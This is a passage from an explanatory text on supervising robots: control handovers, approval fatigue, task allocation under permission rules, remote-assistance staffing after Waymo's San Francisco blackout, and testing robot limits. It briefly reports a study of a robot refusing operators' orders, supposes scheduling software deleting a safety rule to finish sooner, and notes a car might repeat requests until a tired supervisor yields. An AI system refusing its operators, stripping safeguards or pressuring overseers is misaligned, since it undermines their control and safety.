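| Successful transmissions, out of three | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Measurements completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Measurements correct | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The gain in correct measurements could be due to chance, but the first two differences are clear. Nine of the ten students gave at least one order that the independent robot refused, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot, and more like a member of the team.

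This result supports only limited conclusions, because the robot was always right about the deadline, there was nothing on the screen for it to run over, and missing the deadline meant certain failure. Schermerhorn and Scheutz suspected that people would be less relaxed about disobedience from a robot in the same room, and they left the study of robots that act on bad judgement for later work. The way the robot explained itself does carry over to the warehouse, because a packer can dispute a message like "Sorry, I cannot stop right now" when it is followed by a reason.

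### Two parties and one set of wheels

When both sides may take control, each can also take it from the other. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, studied this with robots for disaster sites. A person could drive the robot with a joystick or let it drive itself, and either the person or a program called EMICS could switch between the two. EMICS compared the robot's actual speed with the speed a good route planner would have set. If the gap became too large, EMICS treated it as a sign that the current driver was doing badly and gave control to the other.

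In simulation, people did better at both driving and a second mental task with this arrangement than when only they could switch, and their workload improved. A trial with a real robot revealed a weakness. An operator who slows down to look at a possible victim drives at the same speed as one who is lost, so EMICS takes over. The operator then takes control back, and the two keep overriding each other, which Chiou and colleagues call "conflict for control".

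*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version, HierEMICS, which adds a webcam that estimates whether the operator is facing the screen and a program that infers where the operator is trying to go. The switching program applies its rules in a fixed order. If the operator has looked away while driving, the robot takes over. If the operator is watching and seems to be exploring somewhere on purpose, the operator keeps control. The switching program considers the gap in speed only if neither of these rules applies.

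Thirteen people, eleven of them men, drove a simulated robot through a disaster site once with each system, while solving puzzles about rotated shapes.

| Average per run | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by the participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Changes of control, by either side | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
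| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

Neither the times nor the overall workload differed reliably. The paper gives a p-value of 0.23 for the collisions, which would mean that chance could easily explain the difference, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.023, so the 0.23 is probably a misprint. Because the webcam and the program that guesses intentions were added together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Nearly five conflicts in a run of under five minutes is still a lot, and a forklift driver whose steering conflicted with the automation's once a minute would switch the automation off.

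The opposite fault is a change of control that the person doesn't notice. In a 2012 French experiment, Frédéric Dehais and colleagues had 13 people use a ground robot to identify a target. During the task the battery ran low, and the robot began to drive back to base by itself. Nine of the 13 kept trying to finish the identification instead of letting the robot return. The interface showed the low battery, but people absorbed in a task can miss a visible warning.

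These are small experiments, most of them in simulators and all of them several years old, so the figures shouldn't decide a purchase. The two faults are plausible in any machine with two possible drivers, and a simple procedure for handing over prevents much of both:

1. Whoever wants control announces it. The machine includes its speed, its load and the reason.
2. The other side accepts with a deliberate action. Until then nothing changes, or the machine stops.
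3. One side alone commands the movement, and the handset always shows which.
4. The same steps apply when control goes back.

Panagopoulos and colleagues describe earlier work by other researchers on a rule like the second, in which either side can propose a transfer of control but it happens only if the other side consents. Either side must always be able to stop without the other's consent.

When a machine makes a change to protect itself, it should alert the operators with more than an icon. The operators were watching the camera picture, so the returning robot could have replaced it for a second with the message "Battery low, returning to base".

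### Approving without looking

Even a well-written request fails when people approve it by reflex. People who find nothing wrong with nine requests out of ten, like the supervisor of Sidaoui and colleagues' mapping robot, are learning to approve them without checking.

The best measurements of the habit of ignoring prompts come from outside robotics. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that only 17% of the people they studied paid attention to the list of permissions while installing an Android app. In hospitals, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of their software's drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably justified, because many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts get used to overriding them, and then override relevant ones too.

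Removing requests helps more than training people to concentrate harder, which is unlikely to work for long. Requests can be removed either by permitting the harmless actions outright or by forbidding those that a person could do faster by hand. The remaining requests can ask for an answer that the person has to look to give. For example, a robot that has low confidence in its reading of the floor behind a trolley could ask the packer to tap the spot in the picture where the trolley will end up, and reject a tap in the wrong place. This takes about two seconds longer than pressing a button. It would be tiresome for carrying totes, but trolley pushes happen only a few times a night.

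The handset can also record how long each answer takes. If the median approval time for a trolley push has dropped to 0.8 seconds, nobody is examining the picture. The manager can check by occasionally sending a false request with an image that plainly shows someone behind the trolley, having made sure the robot won't move whatever the answer. If the packers approve three out of ten of these, the chance *q* that a person misses an error is around 30%, and the manager should no longer rely on the approval for much protection.

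## Dividing the work and staffing the supervision

Even a careful approval takes the packer away from packing, so the permission sheet also affects who should do which job. *Task allocation* means deciding which person or machine does each part of the work, and when. A prohibition rules out an assignment, while an approval rule allows it but slows the work because the robot has to wait for an answer. Answering is also a task, and someone on the shift needs time for it.

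### Five jobs before the lorry arrives

Suppose the packer with the handset, a picker and one robot have five jobs to finish. The table gives invented times in minutes.

| Job | Packer | Picker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack a fragile order | 24 | 36 | unable |
| Pick up the fallen totes | 12 | 10 | 8, but rule 3 forbids it |
| Bring full totes to the bench | 30 | 24 | 16 |
| Move four empty trolleys | 10 | 8 | 10, plus any waiting for approval |
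| Return empty totes to the shelves | 18 | 16 | 14 |

If one team member does each job and the order doesn't matter, the work ends when the busiest member finishes:

T = the largest value of (J + A) among the three members

J is the total time a member's jobs take. A is the time that member spends giving approvals or, for the robot, waiting for them.

Suppose first that the robot may push trolleys without asking. In the best plan, the packer packs (24 minutes), the picker picks up the fallen totes and returns the empty ones (26), and the robot brings the full totes and moves the trolleys (26). The team finishes in 26 minutes.

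Now the manager adds rule 6, which requires approval for each push. Each approval takes the packer a minute, including the time to get back into packing, and the robot waits two minutes for it. Under the old plan, the packer would need 28 minutes and the robot 34, so the team would finish eight minutes later than before the rule. It is better to swap two jobs, so that the picker moves the trolleys and the robot returns the empty totes. The packer then needs 24 minutes, the picker 18 and the robot 30, so the team finishes four minutes later than before the rule, and the robot never needs approval. If the packer usually answered within half a minute, the old plan would be faster, at 28 minutes.

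The cost of a rule also depends on the other rules. This table shows the best finishing time with and without each of them.

| | Robot may push trolleys freely | Each push needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Robot may pick up fallen totes | 24 min | 24 min |
| Robot may not pick them up | 26 min | 30 min |

On its own, the prohibition adds two minutes and the approval rule adds none, but together they add six. So it's a mistake to estimate each rule's delay separately and add up the results. The table measures only time, so it doesn't justify dropping rule 3, which is about battery fires.

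Rule 2 slows a robot near people, so the robot takes 17 seconds to travel 20 m of empty aisle and 67 seconds if a picker is close by the whole way. An assignment that puts the picker and the robot in the same aisle will therefore take longer than the time given in the first table.

Five jobs can be divided among three members in 243 ways. Excluding those that have the robot pack or that break the ban on lifting from the floor leaves 108. A spreadsheet is enough to compare these, but a site with thirty jobs needs scheduling software.

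### Who should assign the jobs?

Workers may resent taking orders from such software. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) tested this with a Lego model that stood in for factory assembly. Each team consisted of a participant, an experimenter acting as an assistant, and a PR2 research robot. The team had eight kits of parts, and each kit involved two jobs, fetching and inspecting the parts and then building the kit, for a total of 16. The two people could fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch. Only one team member at a time could use each of the two inspection stations, and the team had to finish a kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

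The 24 participants, recruited around a university, worked once under each of three arrangements. The robot's scheduling program always chose the order of the jobs, so the arrangements differed only in who assigned them.

| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant assigned all of them | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| The participant chose their own, and the robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
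| The robot assigned all of them | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Most of the robot's advantage came from planning. Participants planned only once under each arrangement, and they would probably get faster with practice. The more lasting gain is the roughly 11% difference in assembly time between the first row and the last.

Gombolay and colleagues found that participants rated the team highest when the robot assigned everything, and that they were then most willing to work with it again. The researchers had expected people to like partial control best. One participant called planning for three team members "a headache", but another wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". When participants had a say, they gave themselves 11–12% more work than the robot would have given them.

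In a second experiment, a person replaced the robot and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same software produced the schedule. Participants felt that the human co-leader liked and appreciated them more than the robot had. But authority over the schedule improved people's opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the person. The tendency to take on extra work didn't reappear overall, so it may have been related to working beside a robot.

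These results favour letting software propose the division of work, though they come from sessions of about 15 minutes with people who didn't depend on the job. The software also had accurate times for everyone, because the experimenters had measured them in a training round. A warehouse scheduler's times won't reflect that the picker's knee hurts today. Gombolay and colleagues mention earlier studies in which veteran operators sometimes produced better plans than optimisation software. Some of their participants suggested that the robot assign the jobs but let a person override it when they were overwhelmed or bored, which seems sensible for the warehouse.

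Neither the scheduling software nor the robots are allowed to edit the permission sheet. If the software optimized only for finishing early, it would delete rule 3 to save six minutes.

### Scheduling the supervisor as well

None of the Lego jobs needed anyone's approval. Newer allocation methods take more account of safety and of the supervisor's time.

*Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) includes the distance between worker and robot in task allocation. The method keeps them far apart when they have separate tasks and lets them work close together when they share one. It also has the robot try to motivate a worker before asking them to share a task, on the grounds that low motivation can affect safety. Planning around distance is sound as long as a protective stop still enforces the minimum distance. A worker's motivation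 is much harder to measure, so it would be unwise to let any safeguard depend on it.

The worked case fixed the approval time at one minute, but a tired or inexperienced supervisor may need longer. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) starts from this problem. A person's skill determines which robots they can usefully help, while workload and fatigue change how much help they can give over time. The paper's method, CommHG, therefore assigns jobs and supervisors together. Because it has no central planner, it must also learn which information to request from the rest of the team.

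A machine can also reduce the supervisor's load after sending a request. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep looking for the answer after asking a question and no longer needs the person if it succeeds. The search takes time the agent could otherwise spend on its own work while it waits. For example, a robot that has asked which blue tote to bring could read the labels and withdraw the question if it finds the right one.

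How software should recognise a bad division of work is still an open problem, according to the survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), which suggests defining the conditions for human intervention in terms of safety, feasibility and progress. Two conditions would cover many cases in the warehouse: the scheduler should return the plan to the supervisor if no team member is both able and permitted to do some job, or if the expected finish is later than the lorry's departure.

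### Jobs that depend on each other

The table of five jobs presents each job as something one member can take away and finish alone. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object to this approach in *Coactive Design*. They argue that deciding who does what, or who has authority over what, leaves out how the parts of joint work depend on each other while the work is going on. They borrow the example of a musical duet, which requires the players to do something quite different from playing the same piece alone. They also warn against the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a person's activity without changing anything else, since handing a job to a robot always creates some coordination work.

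Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the work can't continue until they are met. For example, a robot can't enter a room if the only door is shut. Others are "soft", meaning the work could continue without them but goes better with them, such as a warning to watch your step or a message that someone is running late. Every dependency also requires monitoring. Someone waiting for a lift has to watch the doors or listen for a bell, which somebody must have installed.

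In the worked case, the order of the picker's jobs matters if the trolleys block the shelves that hold the full totes. If the picker moves the trolleys first, the new plan still takes 30 minutes, because the robot spends its first 14 minutes returning empty totes. If the picker starts with the fallen totes, the shelves stay blocked until minute 18. The robot waits from minute 14 until then, and the team finishes in 34 minutes, although everyone has the same jobs. The picker also needs a button to report that the way is clear, or the robot has to go and check.

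Johnson and colleagues offer only slight evidence from their own work. In a pilot study, twelve people in teams of two to eight collected coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order, and each person could see only the room they were in. Although there were just two basic tasks, finding a block and delivering it, about 60% of the communication consisted of updates about progress and about where things were. This share grew as the order became more complicated. The teams included no machines, and Johnson and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from the study.

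The objection is convincing, because anyone who has cooked with another person in a small kitchen knows the problem. Allocation methods are still useful, though, because they rule out assignments that a team member can't or isn't allowed to carry out, and they show who has too much to do. Johnson and colleagues accept that a machine with too little ability burdens its team, but they argue that ability and authority aren't enough and that a designer also has to build in support for working together.

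The manager can add a column to the table of jobs that states what each job needs from someone else and how the person or machine doing the job will receive it. Both sides have to be capable of the exchange. For example, if a picker sees a better way round a pallet, suggesting it to the robot helps only if the robot's software accepts suggested routes.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

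*Fan-out* is the number of machines that one person can keep working. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, two computer scientists, proposed a simple estimate in 2003. *Neglect time*, NT, is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. *Interaction time*, IT, is how long a person needs to get it going again. Then

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a robot works for 14 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 15. While one robot is being helped, the other 14 are working.

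This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots never need help at the same time. When two do, one has to wait. Models that include such waiting, like the one that cut predicted numbers of aircraft by up to two thirds, give lower figures. The formula also assumes that the person does nothing else. A packer who can spare a fifth of the shift for the robots can look after about three of them rather than 15. Gombolay and colleagues cite an experiment in which having more than two mobile robots greatly increased people's perceived workload and worsened their performance.

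Large fleets share a pool of supervisors. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles ask and how long an answer takes:

agents busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

If each of 3,000 vehicles makes one request per hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the requests occupy 25 agents (3,000 × 30 / 3,600). Four requests per vehicle per hour would occupy 100.

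These request rates are assumptions. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, none of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey's inquiry disclosed how often its remote staff step in. Waymo's fleet drove more than four million miles a week, so one request per vehicle per hour would mean roughly one every eight miles. The real rate could be much higher or lower.

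A standard queueing formula gives the average wait when requests arrive at random and independently of each other. The last row uses a simpler calculation for an overloaded pool.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Agents busy or needed | Average wait with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | practically none |
| 2.4 | 60 | under a second |
| 2.7 | 67.5 | under ten seconds |
| 4 | 100 | about six minutes |

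A large pool of agents becomes overloaded with very little warning. At 2.4 requests an hour, the agents are busy 86% of the time and the vehicles barely wait, but if requests rise by two thirds, each vehicle waits for minutes. A company that tracks only average response time will learn of the problem when it is already severe, so the share of agents who are busy is a better measure to track.

A small site can't use the same ratio of vehicles to agents as a large one without longer waits. If one agent looked after 43 vehicles that each requested help twice an hour, the average wait would be about 76 seconds. At the same ratio and request rate, 3,000 vehicles sharing 70 agents would hardly wait, because an agent would almost always be free.

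Needless requests take up agents' time too, so reducing false alarms can shorten the queue as much as hiring more agents. The table assumes that vehicles request help independently of each other, which is the assumption most likely to fail when conditions are bad.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first requested confirmation from remote assistance that it could go, and waited at the junction until someone answered.

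Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city gave its own account two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals begin to fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
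| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and starts parking cars or calling them back |
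| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of these, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

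The city identified 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold, so a second queue had formed. SFMTA warns that its records undercount the disruption because staff were busy with the emergency.

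### Why the answers came late

In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo blames a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's product director for driving behaviour, gave city supervisors a similar explanation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped at first, but met more and more dark junctions by the evening and requested more checks. The sun set shortly before five that day, so poor light may also have made the cars less certain, though that is only a guess.

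The spike alone doesn't quite explain the delays. If every one of 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have done the 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. If all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, 70 agents could have answered them in about six minutes. Yet the overload lasted for most of an hour before Waymo suspended the service. Either far fewer agents were available for San Francisco, or each answer took much longer than 30 seconds, or cars sent repeated requests, or the system handled its queue badly. Agents also had the rest of the fleet to look after, and a confirmation at a dark junction full of confused drivers could easily take a few minutes.

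In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that the queue of requests for help was to blame, before Waymo published its explanation. Smith has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests across the driverless car industry, and argues that they can cause spiralling delays worse than a shortage of staff would. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and an agent who helps the car at the back of such a jam achieves nothing until someone frees the car at the front.

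Lost cellular service may have made things worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A car without a connection can't receive an answer, however many agents are free. Waymo's own accounts don't mention the network outage.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. The distinction matters less than it seems, because the software made the cars ask for confirmation and Waymo needed enough staff to answer them. It was reasonable for each car to ask and wait, but nobody had checked what would happen if hundreds did so at once. Waiting in a traffic lane was also a poor fallback, even for a single car.

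### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early on, when its fleet was small, and began to revise them after the power cut. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars in it more context, so they ask less often at dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an internal alert so staff can react sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had created a system for prioritizing problems. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to state the ratio of remote operators to vehicles there, although it had published its worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

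Marking the region is the best of these measures because one person's decision replaces hundreds of identical questions. However, a wrongly marked region affects every car inside it, while an agent who wrongly confirms that a junction is clear endangers only one. Marking may still be worth the risk, especially since the school bus case in Austin showed that an individual human check can fail too.

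Waymo's later problems in California had other reported causes. In July 2026, cars idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). In November, several stalled when heavy rain flooded the city's streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). The same month, California ordered the company off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Adding remote agents would not have fixed the flat batteries. Waymo also needs enough field staff to retrieve stranded cars, and a single cause that disables many cars at once can overload them as quickly as it overloads remote agents.

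### Staffing for a shared cause

An average request rate is enough to plan an ordinary shift. To plan for surges in requests, the designer has to list the events that could make many machines request help at once, such as a power cut, a lost connection, a software update or snow. For each event, the designer estimates the number of requests, starting from how many machines are in the affected area and how often each would request help.

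Suppose 500 cars each met a dark signal every two minutes and asked for help every time. If each answer took 30 seconds, they would occupy 125 agents, more than Waymo has on shift worldwide. Keeping that many people on duty for a rare event would cost more than preventing most of the requests. The operator can stop accepting new trips once, say, 80% of the agents are busy, and send cars to park while they can still do so without help. If it waits until the queue is long, many cars will no longer be able to move.

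*When Should AI Agents Ask?* notes from scheduling theory that it is best to answer the most important questions first when every question takes equally long to answer, only a person can answer it, and the machines have no other work to do while they wait. A car in front of an ambulance should get its answer before one at an empty kerb, even if the second has waited longer. In a jam, a car's importance also includes all the vehicles stuck behind it, so an agent needs a map of the whole street as well as the picture from one car.

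The same problem can occur in the warehouse, even with only four robots. If the lights fail, all four robots lose their camera images at once and send requests to one packer, who is standing in the dark. The manager can avoid this with a rule that every robot stops by itself when the lights go out, keeps its gripper shut and stays put until someone restarts it. The handset then needs to show only one message, with all four robots' positions on the map.

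## Testing the arrangement and changing the permissions

Someone can easily test the rule that every robot stops when the lights go out by switching off the lights. The manager should test every other rule just as directly before the robots work a shift, because the software, the sensors and a tired packer may interact in ways that make the robots behave differently from what is on the sheet.

### Both sides of every boundary

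A robot that never moves would obey every prohibition, so the tester checks each limit twice, once just inside it, where the robot should act, and once just outside it, where the robot should not.

| Rule | Just inside the limit | Just outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1: totes of up to 8 kg | Carries a 7.7 kg tote | Leaves an 8.3 kg tote on the shelf |
| 2: slow within 3.5 m of a person | Drives at 1.2 m/s past a dummy 3.8 m away | Slows to 0.3 m/s near a dummy 3.2 m away |
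| 3: nothing from the floor | Lifts a tote from the bottom shelf | Leaves a tote on the floor alone |
| 5: closed aisles | Enters aisle 6 while its panel reports "open" | Stays out when someone closes the aisle or unplugs the panel |
| 6: approved pushes | Pushes an empty trolley 1.9 m after approval | Doesn't push without approval, and never pushes further than 2 m |

The tests have to use weights close to the limit, since a robot that does not lift a 20 kg tote may still lift one of 9 kg. The weights also have to differ from the limit by more than the measurement error. If the scale in the gripper can be off by 0.2 kg, the robot may lift an 8.1 kg tote even though the software applies the rule correctly.

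Some violations appear only when conditions change midway, so the tester should also close aisle 6 when a robot is two metres from the entrance. The tester should order each forbidden action through every channel that can move a robot, including the maintenance tablet.

If the machine acts outside the limit even once, it fails the test, and the manager withdraws the permission until someone has found the cause. The manager can tolerate a few needless refusals inside the limit, say one in twenty, because they only waste time.

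### Requests, wrong answers and silence

For each trigger, the tester stages one situation that should make the robot ask for help and a similar one that shouldn't. If a packer requests "the blue tote", the robot should ask which one when the shelf holds two blue totes, but not when it holds one blue and one green. It should ask about a cracked handle but not a scuffed one. Without the situations that shouldn't prompt a question, a detector that reacts to anything unusual would pass. The tester should write down the right outcome before each trial, because almost any question looks reasonable afterwards.

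The next tests interfere with the answer.

| What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Approves a push after the deadline | The robot has already started its fallback and ignores the late approval |
| Never answers | The robot does what its message announced and doesn't end up in a fire door |
| Says that a loaded trolley is empty | The robot stays put and reports the weight it has measured |
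| Approves a push towards a dummy that the robot can't see | The force on the dummy stays below the limit |
| Cuts the connection while the robot waits, and again during a push | The robot stops safely, and doesn't use the old approval when the connection returns |

The fourth test is the most revealing because it measures how much harm a packer's mistake can do when the robot has no evidence against the packer's answer. If the trolley crushes the dummy, the arrangement depends on packers never being wrong.

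At least some of the request tests should take place during an ordinary shift, at times the packers don't know in advance, because anyone who comes in specially for a test will read every message.

### A checklist from 809 requirements

A tester who works only from the sheet will test only what the manager thought of. A list of requirements drawn from other people's projects can expose omissions. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compiled 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research. They started with 72 candidate sources and kept 14, including documents from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the standards body ISO. Two researchers independently picked out the statements about teamwork, agreeing on 87% at first, and a third helped settle the rest.

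The researchers began sorting the requirements with the categories of a NASA standard, and widened, narrowed or added categories until every requirement fitted one. The result has six main categories and 21 subcategories. Five experts reviewed it, and the researchers then tried it on 448 requirements from 19 other sources. Of these requirements, 412 fitted an existing subcategory.

The first four rows below are the subcategories on configuration, responsibility, mode changes and safe modes. The other five cover failure, restarts and the limits of the machine's help. The questions adapt these subcategories to the warehouse.

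| Subcategory | Requirements in first and second set | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Robot system configuration | 14, 15 | Which settings may the supervisor change, and what blocks a change beyond the safety limits? |
| Responsibility delineation | 13, 16 | Is it always clear whether a person or a robot should act next? |
| Robot mode change notification | 10, 6 | Does the supervisor learn when a robot enters or leaves maintenance mode? |
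| Robot safe mode | 18, 8 | What does the robot do by itself when it crosses a safety threshold? |
| Safety state preservation | 10, 7 | Does the robot stay safe if a handover fails halfway? |
| Failure recovery | 11, 1 | Does a failure message give the type and severity of the failure? |
| System initiation | 4, 3 | Who restarts a robot, and from where? |
| Override and shut-down | 11, 4 | Can a person stop or take over each robot without creating a new danger? |
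| Decision aid limitation | 3, 0 | Does the robot admit that a problem is beyond it? |

The manager's sheet fails two of these questions. Rule 4 requires a robot to report a fallen tote, but no rule requires anyone to pick it up. The sheet also has no rule to ensure that the supervisor finds out when a technician has left robot 2 in maintenance mode.

Only eight of the 448 requirements in the second set fall in the last four rows. Mavridou and colleagues call this a genuine gap in how people specify such teams. They are probably only partly right, because the second set came mainly from one research conference, whereas machinery law regulates stops and restarts in detail. But a design team that copies its requirements from research papers will inherit the gap, so a low count in the table is a reason to look harder for requirements of that kind.

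### Six measures

The first set of requirements included nine on monitoring people and none on monitoring the robot's performance. Someone has to measure both. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) also calls for metrics that cover the robot's interactions with people as well as its own performance. Six measures are enough for the warehouse.

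| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed situations | Share of situations needing a person in which the robot didn't ask | In ordinary use, a miss leaves no request to count |
| Needless requests | Requests per shift that didn't need a person | A robot that never asks gets a perfect score |
| Answer accuracy | Share of staged requests answered correctly | People take more care if they suspect a test |
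| Response time | Time from request to answer | A packer who approves by reflex is the fastest |
| Boundary violations | Entries in the checker's log, with the amount over the limit | The log covers only what the sensors can measure |
| Work completed | Totes delivered per hour, and minutes of people's time used | The figure improves when the rules get looser |

The manager should count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, because wrong refusals rarely hurt anyone. The manager should also track the slowest 5% of response times and keep unanswered requests in the data. If those requests are left out, a night when many went unanswered can appear to have the fastest responses.

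It is better to set a limit for each of the first five measures and compare work completed only among designs that meet all five limits. A single score cannot combine the measures sensibly, because enough extra totes would offset a crushed foot.

### How little a clean test proves

Suppose the robots go through 300 staged situations that need a person and ask for help in every one. If the true chance of a miss is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

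(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p at 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so robots that miss one situation in a hundred would pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. A clean result therefore supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials, so it is about 10% after 30 trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

In the earlier example, ten situations a night needed a person, so a miss rate of 1% would mean one miss every ten nights. That may be fine for misplaced totes but not for a robot pushing a trolley at someone.

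If the robots miss one situation, 300 trials are no longer enough to support the same 1% figure. That takes about 473 trials with no more than one miss. The tester has to choose the number of trials and the number of misses allowed before the test starts. A supplier who reruns a failed test without repairing anything gets another chance to pass by luck.

Independent trials are hard to achieve. Thirty situations repeated ten times each make 300 trials, but if the robot reacts the same way each time a situation is repeated, they provide little more information than 30 trials. The tester should vary the aisle, the lighting, the tote and the packer's wording.

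By the same arithmetic, suppliers can't establish the reliability of a safety function through trials alone. Four robots would have to run for about 85 years without a dangerous failure to support a claimed rate below one per million hours.

### When to reduce and when to extend permissions

Tests and measures sometimes show that a machine's permissions are too broad or too narrow. In the 2004 paper that introduced the action sets, Bradshaw and colleagues give reasons for reducing or extending permissions. People may reduce them when the machine keeps trying to do things it can't, for instance because it still relies on a sensor they know to be faulty. They may extend them when the machine can do more than it is allowed to.

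A reduction in permissions should take effect at once and cover as little as possible. If robot 3's gripper fails on three totes in an hour, the software can withdraw that robot's permission to lift until a technician has checked the gripper. If all four robots fail on the same type of tote, the totes are more likely to be the cause, and the ban should apply to lifting that type of tote.

Somebody also has to check which duties depended on the lost ability. A robot with a faulty camera can't report fallen totes, so a person has to walk its aisles.

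The paper illustrates an extension with a flying robot that patrols the corridors of a space station, looking for anomalies in the air. The robot has an unused barcode reader, so the crew could permit it to inventory equipment on its rounds. The example draws on the Personal Satellite Assistant, a softball-sized robot designed to fly by itself inside crewed spacecraft (Bradshaw, Sierhuis and colleagues, 2000).

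This is close to an ideal case, because the robot already has the reader and flies the route, and reading a label harms nothing. Letting it open lockers to read the labels inside would add moving doors and a new way to get stuck, so the crew would have to assess and test this as a new action, even though it looks like a small further step.

### Machines that learn where they may act alone

A *competence-aware system* does some of this adjusting itself, using people's reactions. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) introduced the idea, and Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, developed it further. Their running example is a driverless car that comes up behind a parked truck and can pass it only in the oncoming lane. The car can stop, edge out for a better view, or go. For each action, it also chooses one of four levels of autonomy:

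- The person drives.
- The car asks for approval before the manoeuvre.
- The car acts while the person watches, ready to take over.
- The car acts without supervision.

The system plans with three models. The first predicts each action's effects and cost. The second records which levels people currently allow for each action in each situation. The third estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse, override or do nothing, and the car updates this model after every reaction.

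The car's "competence" for an action is the level of autonomy that would have the lowest expected total cost if the car had the exact probability of each passenger reaction. This differs from capability, because a capable car with a distrustful passenger has low competence.

The choice between supervision and handing over the wheel depends heavily on the penalty assigned to each. In one simulation, the penalty was 10 for having the person drive, 1 for supervision, and a further 10 for an override. If *p* is the chance of an override and all penalties count equally, the expected penalty for a single supervised action is 1 + 10*p*. Handing over the wheel has the lower expected penalty only when *p* is above 0.9. These penalties measure effort, so where a late override could mean a crash, the designer would need a far higher penalty or a rule that applies whatever the result of the calculation.

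The car must ask before it tries a level that people haven't allowed. Basich and colleagues call this "gated exploration" and prove that a car that starts within the levels its supervisor would allow will always stay within them. But the proof counts a level as allowed if there is any chance that the supervisor would say yes, so it would also cover a car that repeated its question until a tired supervisor gave in.

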